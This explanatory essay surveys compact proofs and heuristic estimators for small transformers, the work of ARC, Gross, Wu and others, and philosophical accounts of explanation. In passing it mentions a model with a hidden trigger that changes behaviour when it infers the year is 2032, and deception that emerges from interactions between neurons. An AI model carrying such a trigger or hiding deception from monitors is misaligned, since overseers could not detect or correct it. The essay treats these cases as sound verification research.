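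The brute-force program runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. The next program, called cubic, uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies. Take the sequence 5, 17, 40, 12. Mixing 5s with 17s can make the output no worse than the worse of the two would alone. So if the network is correct on 5, 5, 40, 12 and 17, 17, 40, 12, and on the related sequences with the same largest and last numbers, it must also be correct on the original. The program therefore has to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. It also assumes the worst about the order of the numbers, but order hardly affects these networks. The proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the average bound falls only from 99.92 to 95.3 per cent.

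To run in less than cubic time, a program must avoid checking every combination of three numbers. The sub-cubic programs treat every number well below the maximum as if it were the most harmful one, and find the worst case for different parts of the network separately.

Adding up separate worst cases can give a bound far below the true value. Suppose one part contributes 0 or 10 depending on the largest number, and another contributes 10 or 0, so that the total is always 10. The two minimums add up to 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by first moving the average of the second part into the first, which in this example gives the correct total of 10. Without this step, the average bound for the basic sub-cubic proof is 34.9 per cent instead of 70.2.

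The table gives averages over the 151 networks. In the formulas, v is the number of possible tokens (64), k the sequence length (4) and d the width of the network (32).

| Proof | How the cost grows | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | v³k² | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, attention simplified | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 4 million | 67.5% |
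| Sub-cubic, direct path simplified | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2 million | 63.3% |
| Sub-cubic, both simplified | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest treatment of attention | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2 million | 31.6% |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest treatment of attention and direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2 million | 28.3% |

The methods in the last five rows save no computation at this size because the networks are so small. The researchers tried 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. Some were useless. For example, one cruder way of bounding the direct path gave an average bound of 0.0003 per cent, which guarantees the right answer on only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

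They then applied the strategies to 604 more networks with longer sequences or more tokens. In under two minutes, the cubic proof established average accuracies of at least 94.1 per cent for five numbers, 91.4 for ten and 88.4 for twenty. The last case covers about 10³⁶ sequences, so the proof clearly took far less computation than checking them all. Sampling would still give a better estimate of the actual accuracy, which was about 99.5 per cent. Ten thousand random sequences would usually give that figure to within about 0.1 of a percentage point. The proved bound is much lower, but it is certain, whereas an estimate from sampling could be wrong because of an unlucky sample.

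### Does a shorter proof mean more understanding?

Gross and colleagues measured what each proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the structure used in the proof is real. The brute-force proof leaves about a billion, one for every output score on every sequence. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and some of the sub-cubic proofs leave about 4,000. In general, the shorter proofs used more understanding of the network.

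The link also held for individual parts of the network. The researchers never found out how the copying step works so well with such narrow matrices, and they could not bound it without multiplying those matrices in full. This is why v²d appears in every sub-cubic row.

A short proof with a weak bound may still rest on a poor explanation, so the proof's length and the bound's tightness both matter. Several of the shorter proofs treat the attention scores as one simple pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention whatever the last number is. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for networks that fitted this pattern more closely. The relationship was loose, though, and even in the family of proofs where it was clearest, closeness of fit accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in the bound.

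### Compounding structureless errors

Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle they identified "compounding structureless errors". A simplified description of a matrix leaves a small remainder that looks like noise. Because a network multiplies many matrices together, a proof has to allow for the worst way these remainders could combine.

Suppose that each remainder is a table of 100 by 100 entries, all either +0.1 or −0.1, with no pattern in the signs. Each entry in the product of two such tables is a sum of 100 terms of size 0.01. With random signs most of the terms cancel, and the sum is typically about 0.1. If we know only the sizes of the entries, we have to allow for the case where every sign agrees and the sum is 1. Each further multiplication leaves the typical size at 0.1 but multiplies the worst case by ten:

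| Tables multiplied | Typical entry | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 100 |

The worst case is possible, since a table filled entirely with +0.1 reaches it. We could multiply the tables to check whether it occurs, but the short proof was supposed to avoid that computation.

The Max-of-K networks have only one layer, and their attention scores come from a product of four matrices. A simple approximation to the whole product has a small error. But when the researchers approximated the matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, and the resulting guarantee about accuracy was trivial.

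Gross and colleagues argue that proofs are hard to scale up largely because networks are hard to understand, so better interpretability should lead to better proofs. This is plausible for the parts of a network that have structure, but less convincing for the noise. In the example with the tables, the signs cancel because nothing makes them agree, and there is no further mechanism to discover. The researchers themselves suspect that in many cases there is no short, readable account of why noise does not build up.

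The Alignment Research Center (ARC) relates this to a familiar problem in mathematics, where it is hard to prove that something lacks structure. As of 2024, for instance, nobody had proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. This is partly why ARC expects proofs to fail on large networks. Its estimate for the Max-of-K networks, which approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, comes much closer to their true accuracy.

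### Proofs for groups and modular addition

Later work applied the method to networks with ReLU neurons. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine rearrangements of five objects. Each network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one and then the other, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

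Two earlier teams had reverse-engineered networks of this kind and explained them differently. One team found that each neuron responds identically to whole blocks of rearrangements. The other found that each neuron works with a particular matrix representation of the rearrangements, but did not explain how the ReLUs multiply the matrices. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed, which in a typical case involves five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space. Every rearrangement of the objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection that shuffles these points, and the network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points.

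When all 25 pairs are present and fit together properly, the score of a candidate answer depends only on the difference between that answer and the correct one. Such an ideal network is therefore either right on all 14,400 inputs or wrong on all of them, and a single forward pass is enough to determine which.

The verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation, which labels every neuron with its place in this scheme. It does not take the labels on trust. It proceeds as follows:

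1. It builds an ideal network from the labels.
2. It calculates by how much the correct answer leads in the ideal network.
3. For each input, it bounds how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones.
4. It counts the input as correct if the lead is larger than the possible difference.

If the correct answer leads by 10 and the discrepancy could reduce the lead by at most 7, the real network must be right. If the discrepancy could reduce the lead by 12, the verifier counts the input as wrong, even though the network may well get it right.

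The verifier proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks. Its bounds were near 100 per cent for about half the networks and a vacuous 0 for most of the others. The average bound was 50.4 per cent, although brute force showed that the true average accuracy was 100 per cent. A verifier built on the older explanation in terms of blocks gave a vacuous bound for every network.

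Many of the proofs failed because pairs of points were missing from the network or its neurons did not fit together as the explanation required. The average bound was 91.7 per cent among the 55 networks where the researchers found neither defect, so the failed proofs had exposed real gaps in the explanation. Experiments were less informative. An earlier team had used interventions to support the explanation in terms of blocks. When Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network where that explanation could not be true, the results still supported it.

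A vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because whoever turned the explanation into a verifier may have been more pessimistic than necessary. The verifier also saved only a modest amount of time, taking 0.75 seconds on average compared with 2.20 for brute force, although the advantage would grow with larger groups.

For modular addition, the missing step was to calculate why a layer of ReLUs produces the products of sines and cosines that earlier researchers had observed. Yip and colleagues (2024) found that the layer in effect performs numerical integration. Suppose a neuron with phase φ receives cos(wa − φ) + cos(wb − φ). By a standard identity, this equals 2cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2 − φ). If many neurons have phases spread evenly around the circle, and the output weights are proportional to cos(2φ), then the sum over the neurons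 approximates an integral over φ:

∫ ReLU(cos(wa − φ) + cos(wb − φ)) · cos(2φ) dφ = (4/3) · |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b))

The right-hand side has the form of the Pizza algorithm. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle under the curve, so a proof can bound the difference between the rectangles' total area and the integral without running every pair of inputs through every neuron. According to Wu and colleagues, this gave bounds on the model's error in linear time. The percentages for the other networks are certified accuracies, so they can't be compared directly with these error bounds.

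In a later philosophical paper from this line of work, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four interpretability methods by the qualities that philosophers of science look for in a theory, such as accuracy, simplicity and the ability to unify separate observations. They judge compact proofs promising because the method takes many of these qualities into account. This supports using proofs to grade explanations of small networks, but it does not reduce the computation that proofs require for large ones.

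### Would AI-written proofs change this?

AI can reduce the labour of finding a proof, which is separate from the computation needed to check it. Gross and colleagues note that starting any verification project takes a lot of upfront work. Their own project required new theorems and a hundred variants of one strategy for a single toy task. AI can now take over a good deal of this kind of work, as the 2026 competition showed. Two researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months. It settled 3,108 of the problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers found no incorrect results among them.

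AI might also find shorter proofs by noticing structure that people have missed. The observation about weighted averages reduced the computation for the Max-of-4 proof from 140 trillion operations to 34 million, and a capable system could look for similar shortcuts in thousands of networks. But no system can find a short proof if none exists. One bad input is enough to show that a network violates a property, and anyone can check that input with a single forward pass. There may be no comparably short way to show that a network has no bad inputs. Most complexity theorists believe that no short proof exists for some problems of this kind, including some of the networks built from lists of true-or-false conditions.

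Reliance on AI-written provers would also make independent checking more important. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition returned at least one result that the organisers scored as incorrect, in some cases because of an invalid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to supply a checkable proof whenever they report that a property holds. Rounding also complicates verification, because many methods assume exact real arithmetic while computers run networks with limited precision. A result very close to a boundary can therefore change with the software that runs the network.

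If proofs were checkable, it would not matter whether a person or an AI had written the prover, since a small, trusted program could confirm each result. The length of the proofs would still limit what anyone could check. If the leftover errors in a large network behave like the random signs in the tables, even an excellent prover would have to do the full multiplication or give up the guarantee.

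## What can take the place of proof?

A proof that many small terms cancel, like the random signs in the tables, has to rule out every case in which they add up to a large total. Proving this without computing the sum requires finding a property of the terms that prevents a large total, and signs with no pattern may not have one.

Mathematicians face the same difficulty with the digits of π. They believe that π is normal, meaning that in the long run each digit makes up a tenth of its decimal expansion, each pair of digits a hundredth, and so on. In the first million decimal places, the rarest digit is 6, which appears 99,548 times, and the most common is 5, which appears 100,359 times. If the digits were random, each count would typically differ from 100,000 by about 300. The counts fit the belief, but 5 could still become more common than the other digits much further along. Mathematicians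 are confident partly because nobody knows of anything that would make the digits uneven. In 2023, Timothy Gowers asked why mathematicians believe statements they cannot prove, and proposed the principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason.

In their 2022 paper on the presumption of independence, Christiano and colleagues suggest that facts like this are very common and that many of them have no proof. Suppose a complicated rule assigns 0 or 1 to every whole number, with no apparent bias. Almost certainly, more than 1 per cent of the first N values are 1s for every N above 100. A proof would need some special structure in the rule, and if there is none, the claim is true but unprovable. On this view, mathematicians prove as much as they do partly because they avoid subjects that lack such structure.

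### The presumption of independence

Without a proof, we can still make a best guess. Suppose we know the probabilities of two events, A and B, but nothing about how they are related. Under the presumption of independence, we estimate the probability of both as P(A) × P(B), and revise the estimate if someone points out a link. Similarly, we estimate the average of a product, E[XY], as E[X] × E[Y]. After accounting for a known link, we presume that whatever remains is independent.

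The standard example is counting twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The prime number theorem implies that a number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, which is 1 in 13.8 at a million. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln x)², or 1 in 191 at a million. Adding this up over all x below a million gives an estimate of 6,247 pairs.

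The two events are not independent, however. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate instead. The chance that neither number is a multiple of 3 is 1/3, because x must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Under independence it would be 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, so we multiply the estimate by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. The same reasoning gives a factor of 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7, and the factors get closer to 1 as the primes get larger.

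| Links taken into account | Estimated pairs below a million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,247 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 12,494 |
| By 2 and 3 | 9,370 |
| By 2, 3 and 5 | 8,785 |
| By 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 8,541 |
| By every prime | 8,248 |

The true number is 8,169, so the final estimate is about 1 per cent too high. The remark about odd numbers is true and relevant, but by itself it made the estimate worse, changing it from 1,922 too low to 4,325 too high.

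The expected number of pairs keeps growing as the range grows. If we also treat different pairs as independent, the probability that there are infinitely many is 1. The uncorrected argument gives the same probability for pairs of primes that differ by 1, yet 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The probability of 1 therefore accounts for bad luck in where the primes fall, but not for a link between them that nobody has noticed.

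### A wrong estimate and its correction

The estimate changed more for the equation a³ + b³ = c³. If we treat "is a sum of two cubes" and "is a cube" as independent, the equation almost certainly has solutions in positive whole numbers, though we should expect only about three with a and b up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time. But a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and a much more careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0.

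Christiano and colleagues regard this case as unusual. Euler conjectured in 1769 that three fourth powers never add up to another fourth power, but the heuristic argument predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988. The smallest solution is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

They also sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they judged for themselves what was convincing.

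### Heuristic estimators

These arguments depend on a mathematician's sense of which assumptions are fair. Christiano, Neyman and Xu want a program to make that judgement, as a proof checker does for proofs. A heuristic estimator, G, takes a quantity Y and an argument π (here a label, not the number) and returns a best guess, G(Y | π). The estimator always returns a number, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof. The estimator must also combine several arguments, because a later one may undermine an earlier one. It does not look for arguments itself, so the quality of its guess depends on the arguments it receives.

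*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by estimating the sum of 20 digits, the sixth decimal places of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, the expected value of each digit is 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the sixth decimal of √101 is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5, or 90.5. A proof that the next digit is 4 brings it back to 90. After all 20 proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

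The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have:

- **Constants.** The estimate of a fixed number is that number.
- **Linearity.** The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- **Respect for proofs.** Given a proof that X is at least 0, the estimate of X is at least 0, whatever other arguments come with it.
- **Irrelevant arguments.** An argument that has no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X unchanged.
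- **Order and repetition.** Rearranging or repeating the arguments makes no difference.
- **Presumption of independence.** If no argument links X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

The properties about irrelevant arguments and independence are still informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "links" precisely.

In 2022 the researchers knew of no estimator with all six properties. A simple candidate takes the midpoint between the best proven bounds. Suppose that A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint rule then gives 1/2 for each of AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B). The four quantities always add up to 1, but their estimates add up to 2.

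The researchers' best candidate tracks averages, covariances (which measure how two quantities vary together) and similar higher-order statistics, and sets any it does not track to zero. The only criterion it fails is respect for proofs. For example, suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9. If we set the unknown covariance of X and Z to zero, the estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is −1.2, which is impossible for a square. Here 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 is a better default, and it gives an estimate of 0.42. For the higher-order statistics, the researchers knew of no fix that avoids exponential computation.

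*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives an algorithm for circuits of logic gates that satisfies linearity and respect for proofs. But uninformative arguments can change the algorithm's estimates, so those two properties don't guarantee sensible behaviour.

### Should an estimator be able to predict its own errors?

The 2024 paper looked for a further property that would rule out unreasonable estimators. Its starting point is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If we could tell today that tomorrow's argument would raise our estimate, we should raise it now. In probability theory this is the law of iterated expectations. The version for estimators is

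G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′),

where Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a smaller set contained in it. In the example with square roots, an estimator that has seen no proofs should expect its estimate after the first proof to be 90, although it will in fact be 90.5.

The equation is hard to use. A program could satisfy it by recognising questions of this form and copying out the required answer, and we would learn nothing about its other estimates. Because the equation concerns the estimator's guesses about its own output, we can also learn little from it about simple cases until someone has written the estimator.

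Christiano and colleagues therefore tried an external test, in which the errors must average to zero over a known distribution of problems and be uncorrelated with the estimates being combined. For one simple family of problems, finding the best weighted combination of two estimates was as hard as counting the solutions to a list of true-or-false conditions. In another family, the combination that passed the test gave negative estimates for some tables of numbers whose true value cannot be negative. The choice of distribution is also arbitrary. They concluded that the test was inadequate, but had no replacement that satisfied them.

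### One sum, two estimates

For some problems, we can write down a reasonable estimator without a general theory. In Winer's example, the problem is to estimate the average of the Liouville function λ up to 2³⁰ from m known values. Sampling and the heuristic estimate both add up these values, but sampling divides the sum by m and the heuristic estimate divides it by 2³⁰.

Sampling in effect fills in each unseen value with the average of the seen ones, while the heuristic estimate fills it in with 0. If the values behave like independent coin flips, 0 is the better choice. When a quarter of the values are known, the heuristic estimate typically has half the error of sampling. The two estimates agree once every value is known.

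Winer notes in the essay for the Alignment Research Center that a nineteenth-century mathematician could not have proved either of the estimate's assumptions, that +1 and −1 are equally common and that values at different numbers are uncorrelated. But one can presume both as long as one knows of no reason to think otherwise.

If the presumption were wrong, the heuristic estimate could be far off. Suppose 60 per cent of the values were +1. The true average would be 0.2, and 1,000 samples would estimate it to within about 0.03. The heuristic estimate from the same 1,000 points would be about 0.0000002.

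Winer draws the more general lesson that a large object should be broken into pieces that are both simple and independent of one another. A single neuron is too simple to be deceptive, but checking a network one neuron at a time would miss any deception that arises from interactions between neurons. In the Liouville example, the pieces are single values of λ, and the estimate assumes that they are independent.

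### An estimator for a small transformer

In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) applied the presumption of independence to a one-layer transformer much like those in the Max-of-K proofs. The network was trained to pick the largest of ten different numbers from 1 to 64, a task with about 5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs. Wu estimated the network's "soft accuracy", the average probability it gives to the correct answer.

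The calculation runs as follows:

1. Fix the largest number, v, and the last number in the sequence. Calculate from the weights how the attention scores are distributed, for the largest number and for the others. This step needs no default assumptions.
2. Convert the scores into shares of attention. The largest number's share is eˢ divided by the sum of such terms over all ten positions, where s is its score. Treat the ten terms as independent, then average over the possible last numbers.
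3. Work out the output score of each of the 64 candidate answers. It is the sum of what the attention head copies from the largest number, what it copies from the other nine, a direct contribution from the last number, and a constant. Treat these parts as independent, and treat the attention a position gets as independent of what the head copies from it.
4. Convert the 64 output scores into the probability that the network gives to v, again treating them as independent, and take the mean.
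5. Repeat for every v, and average the results according to how likely each v is to be the largest. For example, 64 is the largest in 10/64 of inputs, or about 16 per cent.

Wu summarised each distribution by ten numbers, the averages of its lowest tenth, its next tenth and so on. To combine two distributions, the program calculates the result for each of the 100 pairs, sorts the results and averages them in groups of ten. The whole estimate took about three seconds.

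Several of the assumptions are false. These networks give larger numbers more attention, so attention and content are linked, and the same shares of attention feed into all 64 output scores. Even so, the estimate for the fully trained network was 0.99992, against a true value of 0.99990.

Good estimates are easier to make for a network that is almost always right, so Wu also made 100 damaged copies by adding random noise to every parameter. The estimates for these copies followed the true values but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Using more than ten numbers per distribution consistently lowered the estimates. Wu had not used the results to adjust the method, which makes the agreement more convincing.

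Sampling still did better than the estimator here. Wu measured the true values with 10,000 random inputs, which gives an error of at most half a percentage point. The estimator does have an advantage over proof. For sequences of ten, the cubic proof of Gross and colleagues certified an average accuracy of 91.4 per cent, although for different networks and by a stricter measure. Wu suspected that the argument was too long to be a good explanation under ARC's standard of surprise accounting, which counts every coincidence in an explanation against it.

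### True arguments that mislead

Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument may not bring us closer to the truth if the person supplying it wants a particular answer. For example, someone who wanted a high estimate for the number of twin primes could point out the factor of 2 that raises the estimate and leave out the other factors, which lower it.

Deliberate selection can cause much larger errors. For example, a sum of 1,000 terms, each +1 or −1 with no pattern, is typically about 30 above or below zero, and the default estimate is 0. Calculating only the 500 or so positive terms raises the estimate to about 500, even though every step of the argument is correct.

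An opponent could reply by calculating the negative terms. That works for 1,000 terms, though it requires doing the whole sum, but Christiano and colleagues show that it can fail for infinite sums. Suppose that each term is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, divided by a slowly growing number so that the total is finite. If two debaters take turns revealing terms, the one arguing for a high total moves the estimate further per turn than the other does, so the estimate grows without limit. Proven upper and lower bounds don't solve the problem either, since in another example the estimate can swing between the bounds forever.

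They answer that these quantities are badly behaved and that ordinary ones seem to be safe. They concede that if a subtler version of the problem affected arbitrary quantities, it would call the whole project into question. Surprise accounting would favour short arguments over long lists of selected terms, which helps in the search for good arguments, but it would not stop a bad argument from leading an estimator to a wrong estimate.

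This matters for neural networks because the arguments would probably come from an automated search. The 2024 paper suggests that gradient descent might find them while the network trains. A search that rewards arguments for making a network look accurate selects them by the answer they give. Correcting for that would require reasoning about how the search chose them, but a heuristic estimator makes no assumptions about how its arguments were chosen.

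### Can a better argument always repair a bad one?

ARC accepts that heuristic arguments can be wrong, but holds that whenever one fails, a more sophisticated argument exists that explains the failure and corrects the estimate. If the Liouville values were correlated, for example, someone could supply the reason as advice.

Christiano and colleagues made such a repair when estimating the total weight of all the round trips that visit every point in a network exactly once, where a trip's weight is the product of the weights of its links. One estimate used the links leaving each point and another used the links arriving. Combining the two under a presumption of independence worked well on many random networks, but when a few links were very heavy it did worse than the crudest estimate. The derivation involved picking links at random in proportion to their weight, so the same heavy link could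 be picked twice. A set with a repeated link can't have exactly one link leaving each point, or exactly one arriving at each, so the two conditions were not independent. Correcting for repeated links typically gave a better estimate than either of the original two.

In this case, as with the cubes, people knew the estimate was wrong because they could compare it with actual results. ARC most wants estimates for behaviour too rare to appear in tests, such as that of Hilton's model, which changes when it infers that the year is 2032. A bad estimate of such behaviour would look just like a good one, so nothing would prompt anyone to look for a better argument.

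The reply also requires a general way to state the better argument and combine it with the old one, and neither the 2022 paper nor the 2024 paper found one. Wu could not clearly separate the estimator from the argument and treated them as a single object built for one kind of network. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for just over a year, became sceptical of its programme and set out the main difficulties in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025).

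ARC has since put more effort into estimators for particular kinds of computation, where researchers can choose the default assumptions to suit the problem. It still needs a way to correct those assumptions when a network has structure they don't account for. Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

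## When does a derivation count as an explanation?

Running a Max-of-4 network on all 16.8 million input sequences proves exactly how accurate it is. Every step is a valid deduction from the weights, but someone who read the whole proof would still not know why the network gets the answers right. A deductive explanation therefore has to meet a standard beyond validity. Philosophers of science have long looked for such a standard, and researchers have recently proposed measurable versions for neural networks.

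### Explanation as deduction from laws

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) held that to explain a fact is to deduce it from general laws and particular conditions. For instance, when someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that the water is hot. The laws are that glass and mercury expand when heated, that mercury expands more, and that glass conducts heat slowly. It follows that the mercury drops at first, because the glass tube widens before the mercury warms, and then rises as the mercury expands more than the glass.

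Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for an explanation. The fact being explained must follow logically from the premises, the derivation must need the general laws among them, the premises must be testable by observation, and they must be true. On this account, an explanation has the same logical form as a prediction and differs from it only in that we already know the result.

*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* links this model to ARC's idea of deriving behaviour from structure. The fit is imperfect because a network's behaviour follows from its weights and inputs by mathematics alone, so the derivation needs no law of nature and strictly fails the second requirement. The closest substitute for a law is a general theorem, such as the one in the Max-of-4 proofs that covers every network of a given architecture. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count it as a merit when an explanation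 appeals to general principles, but they do not require it. They rate compact proofs as middling in this respect, and circuits and sparse autoencoders as poor.

A footnote in the 1948 paper gives an example closer to the problem with brute-force proofs. Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from the combined statement "Kepler's laws and Boyle's law of gases are true", but this derivation doesn't explain them because the premise already contains them, whereas deriving them from Newton's laws does. Hempel and Oppenheim could not say in general what separates the two cases, so they limited their formal definition to explanations of particular events. The last step of a brute-force proof resembles the derivation from Kepler's and Boyle's laws, since it derives a general statement about accuracy from a list of all its instances.

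### Valid deductions that explain nothing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes the standard counterexamples to this model. One is that we can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, which explains the shadow's length, but we can also use the same laws to deduce the pole's height from its shadow and the angle of the sun, which does not explain why the pole is that tall.

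Another counterexample concerns a man who regularly takes birth-control pills. No man who does so becomes pregnant, so we can validly deduce that he won't, but the pills are not the reason. The philosopher Wesley Salmon concluded that an explanation, unlike an argument, fails if it includes irrelevant premises.

The flagpole example is only a weak objection to deductive explanations of networks, because these explanations start from the weights by definition and can follow the order in which the network computes its layers. We can sometimes reason backwards, from outputs to weights. If we know that a neuron computes the ReLU of a weighted sum, and it outputs 3 on the input (1, 0) and 4 on (0, 1), its weights must be 3 and 4. But those outputs don't explain the weights, which came from training.

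A derivation can be a poor explanation because it includes irrelevant details. On Gaussian inputs, the neuron with weights of 3 and 4 has the same mean output as one with weights of 5 and 0. Someone who calculated the mean by summing the outputs over a fine grid of inputs would use the 3 and the 4 at every point and never notice this. Brute force has this defect in an extreme form, because it uses every weight on every input and never identifies which weights could have been different without changing the result.

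### Which proofs explain?

Mathematicians also distinguish proofs that show why a theorem is true from proofs that show only that it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* traces the distinction to Aristotle. In antiquity, Proclus complained about Euclid's proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. The proof extends one side and uses the angle this forms outside the triangle, but the sum would be the same without the extension.

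Modern philosophers disagree about what makes a derivation explanatory. Mark Steiner proposed that an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of an object in the theorem, so that varying the property yields related theorems. Philip Kitcher held that a derivation explains by belonging to a body of knowledge that derives many conclusions from a few patterns of argument. Marc Lange argues that explaining a symmetrical result requires a proof from a symmetry in the set-up. For example, the non-real roots of a polynomial with real coefficients come in pairs, a + bi and a − bi. Algebraic manipulation can prove this, but on Lange's view the reason is that swapping i and −i leaves the rules of complex arithmetic unchanged. Critics have found difficulties with all three proposals, and philosophers still dispute whether proofs by induction explain anything.

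Lange's idea applies well to at least one result about networks. In the ideal networks that combine rearrangements of five objects, symmetry makes all the inputs equivalent, which is why a single forward pass shows how the network behaves on all of them. Other philosophers test an explanation by asking what would have happened if the explaining fact had been false. Critics object that it is hard to make sense of a world in which 13 is not prime. That objection has much less force for networks, because anyone can change a weight and run the network again.

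None of these accounts gives a way to score an explanation. Compact proofs do, because a better explanation should allow a shorter proof of a tighter bound. But length and tightness are measured in different units, so the criterion doesn't determine which explanation is better when one proof is shorter and the other gives a tighter bound. For example, the cubic Max-of-4 proof gives a tighter bound than the sub-cubic ones but takes more computation.

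### Counting surprise in bits

The Alignment Research Center proposed surprise accounting as a way to put both parts in the same unit. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. The score of an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

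The first term counts the coincidences or free choices in the explanation. The second measures how surprising the behaviour would still be to someone who knew the explanation. A lower total is better. Statisticians use a similar sum, the Bayesian information criterion, to penalise models for fitting badly and for having many parameters.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The top half combines the inputs in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one value remains, which takes seven gates. The bottom half has the same shape and uses the same eight inputs. A final gate combines the two halves, and some of the wires pass through a NOT. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. The explanation develops in four stages:

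1. **No explanation.** Each output might as well be a coin flip, so 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits. The total is 0 + 256 = 256.
2. **The final gate is an OR.** It could have been an AND, so this costs 1 bit. An OR of two random values is TRUE three-quarters of the time, which reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The total is 1 + 106.25 = 107.25.
3. **The NOTs follow a pattern.** Each of the 15 wires in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. On the eight pairs of input wires, exactly one wire has a NOT. On each of the other seven pairs, both wires have one or neither does. This costs another 15 bits. Paired input wires now always carry opposite values, a correlation of −1. If the gates are otherwise random, the correlation halves at each layer and reaches −0.125 at the final gate. The chance of TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125, or about 0.78, and the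 total is 16 + 91.17 = 107.17.
4. **The gates are opposites.** Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. The seven pairs cost 7 bits. Since "not (p and q)" means the same as "(not p) or (not q)", the bottom half is the exact negation of the top. One of the two is always TRUE, so the final OR is too. The total is 23 + 0 = 23.

### When to stop looking

ARC tests whether a better explanation might exist by comparing the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. For a trained network, that optimisation is the training. Optimisation can also be measured in bits. Picking the best of 1,024 random circuits applies 10 bits of selection, because we can expect it to find something with a chance of about 1 in 2¹⁰. If a designer had applied 23 bits of selection and our best explanation still left a total of 107, the selection would be far too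 weak to account for so much coincidence, so we must have missed some structure. If the two numbers match, we have no reason to expect a better explanation.

The designer of this circuit chose the top half at random and then made the bottom half its negation, which fixed 23 yes-or-no choices. ARC concluded that no further structure remained unless the construction was accidentally redundant, which it was. We can change any gate in the bottom half from AND to OR, or back, without affecting what the circuit computes, provided we also add or remove a NOT on each of the gate's three wires. There are seven such gates, so 2⁷ bottom halves behave identically, and only one has the pattern in ARC's explanation. A better explanation first moves all the NOTs back to the inputs, which is routine algebra and involves no luck. It then needs only eight opposite inputs, seven opposite gates and the final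 OR, for a total of 16 bits. We should therefore compare an explanation with the number of choices the behaviour required, which may be smaller than the number the designer fixed.

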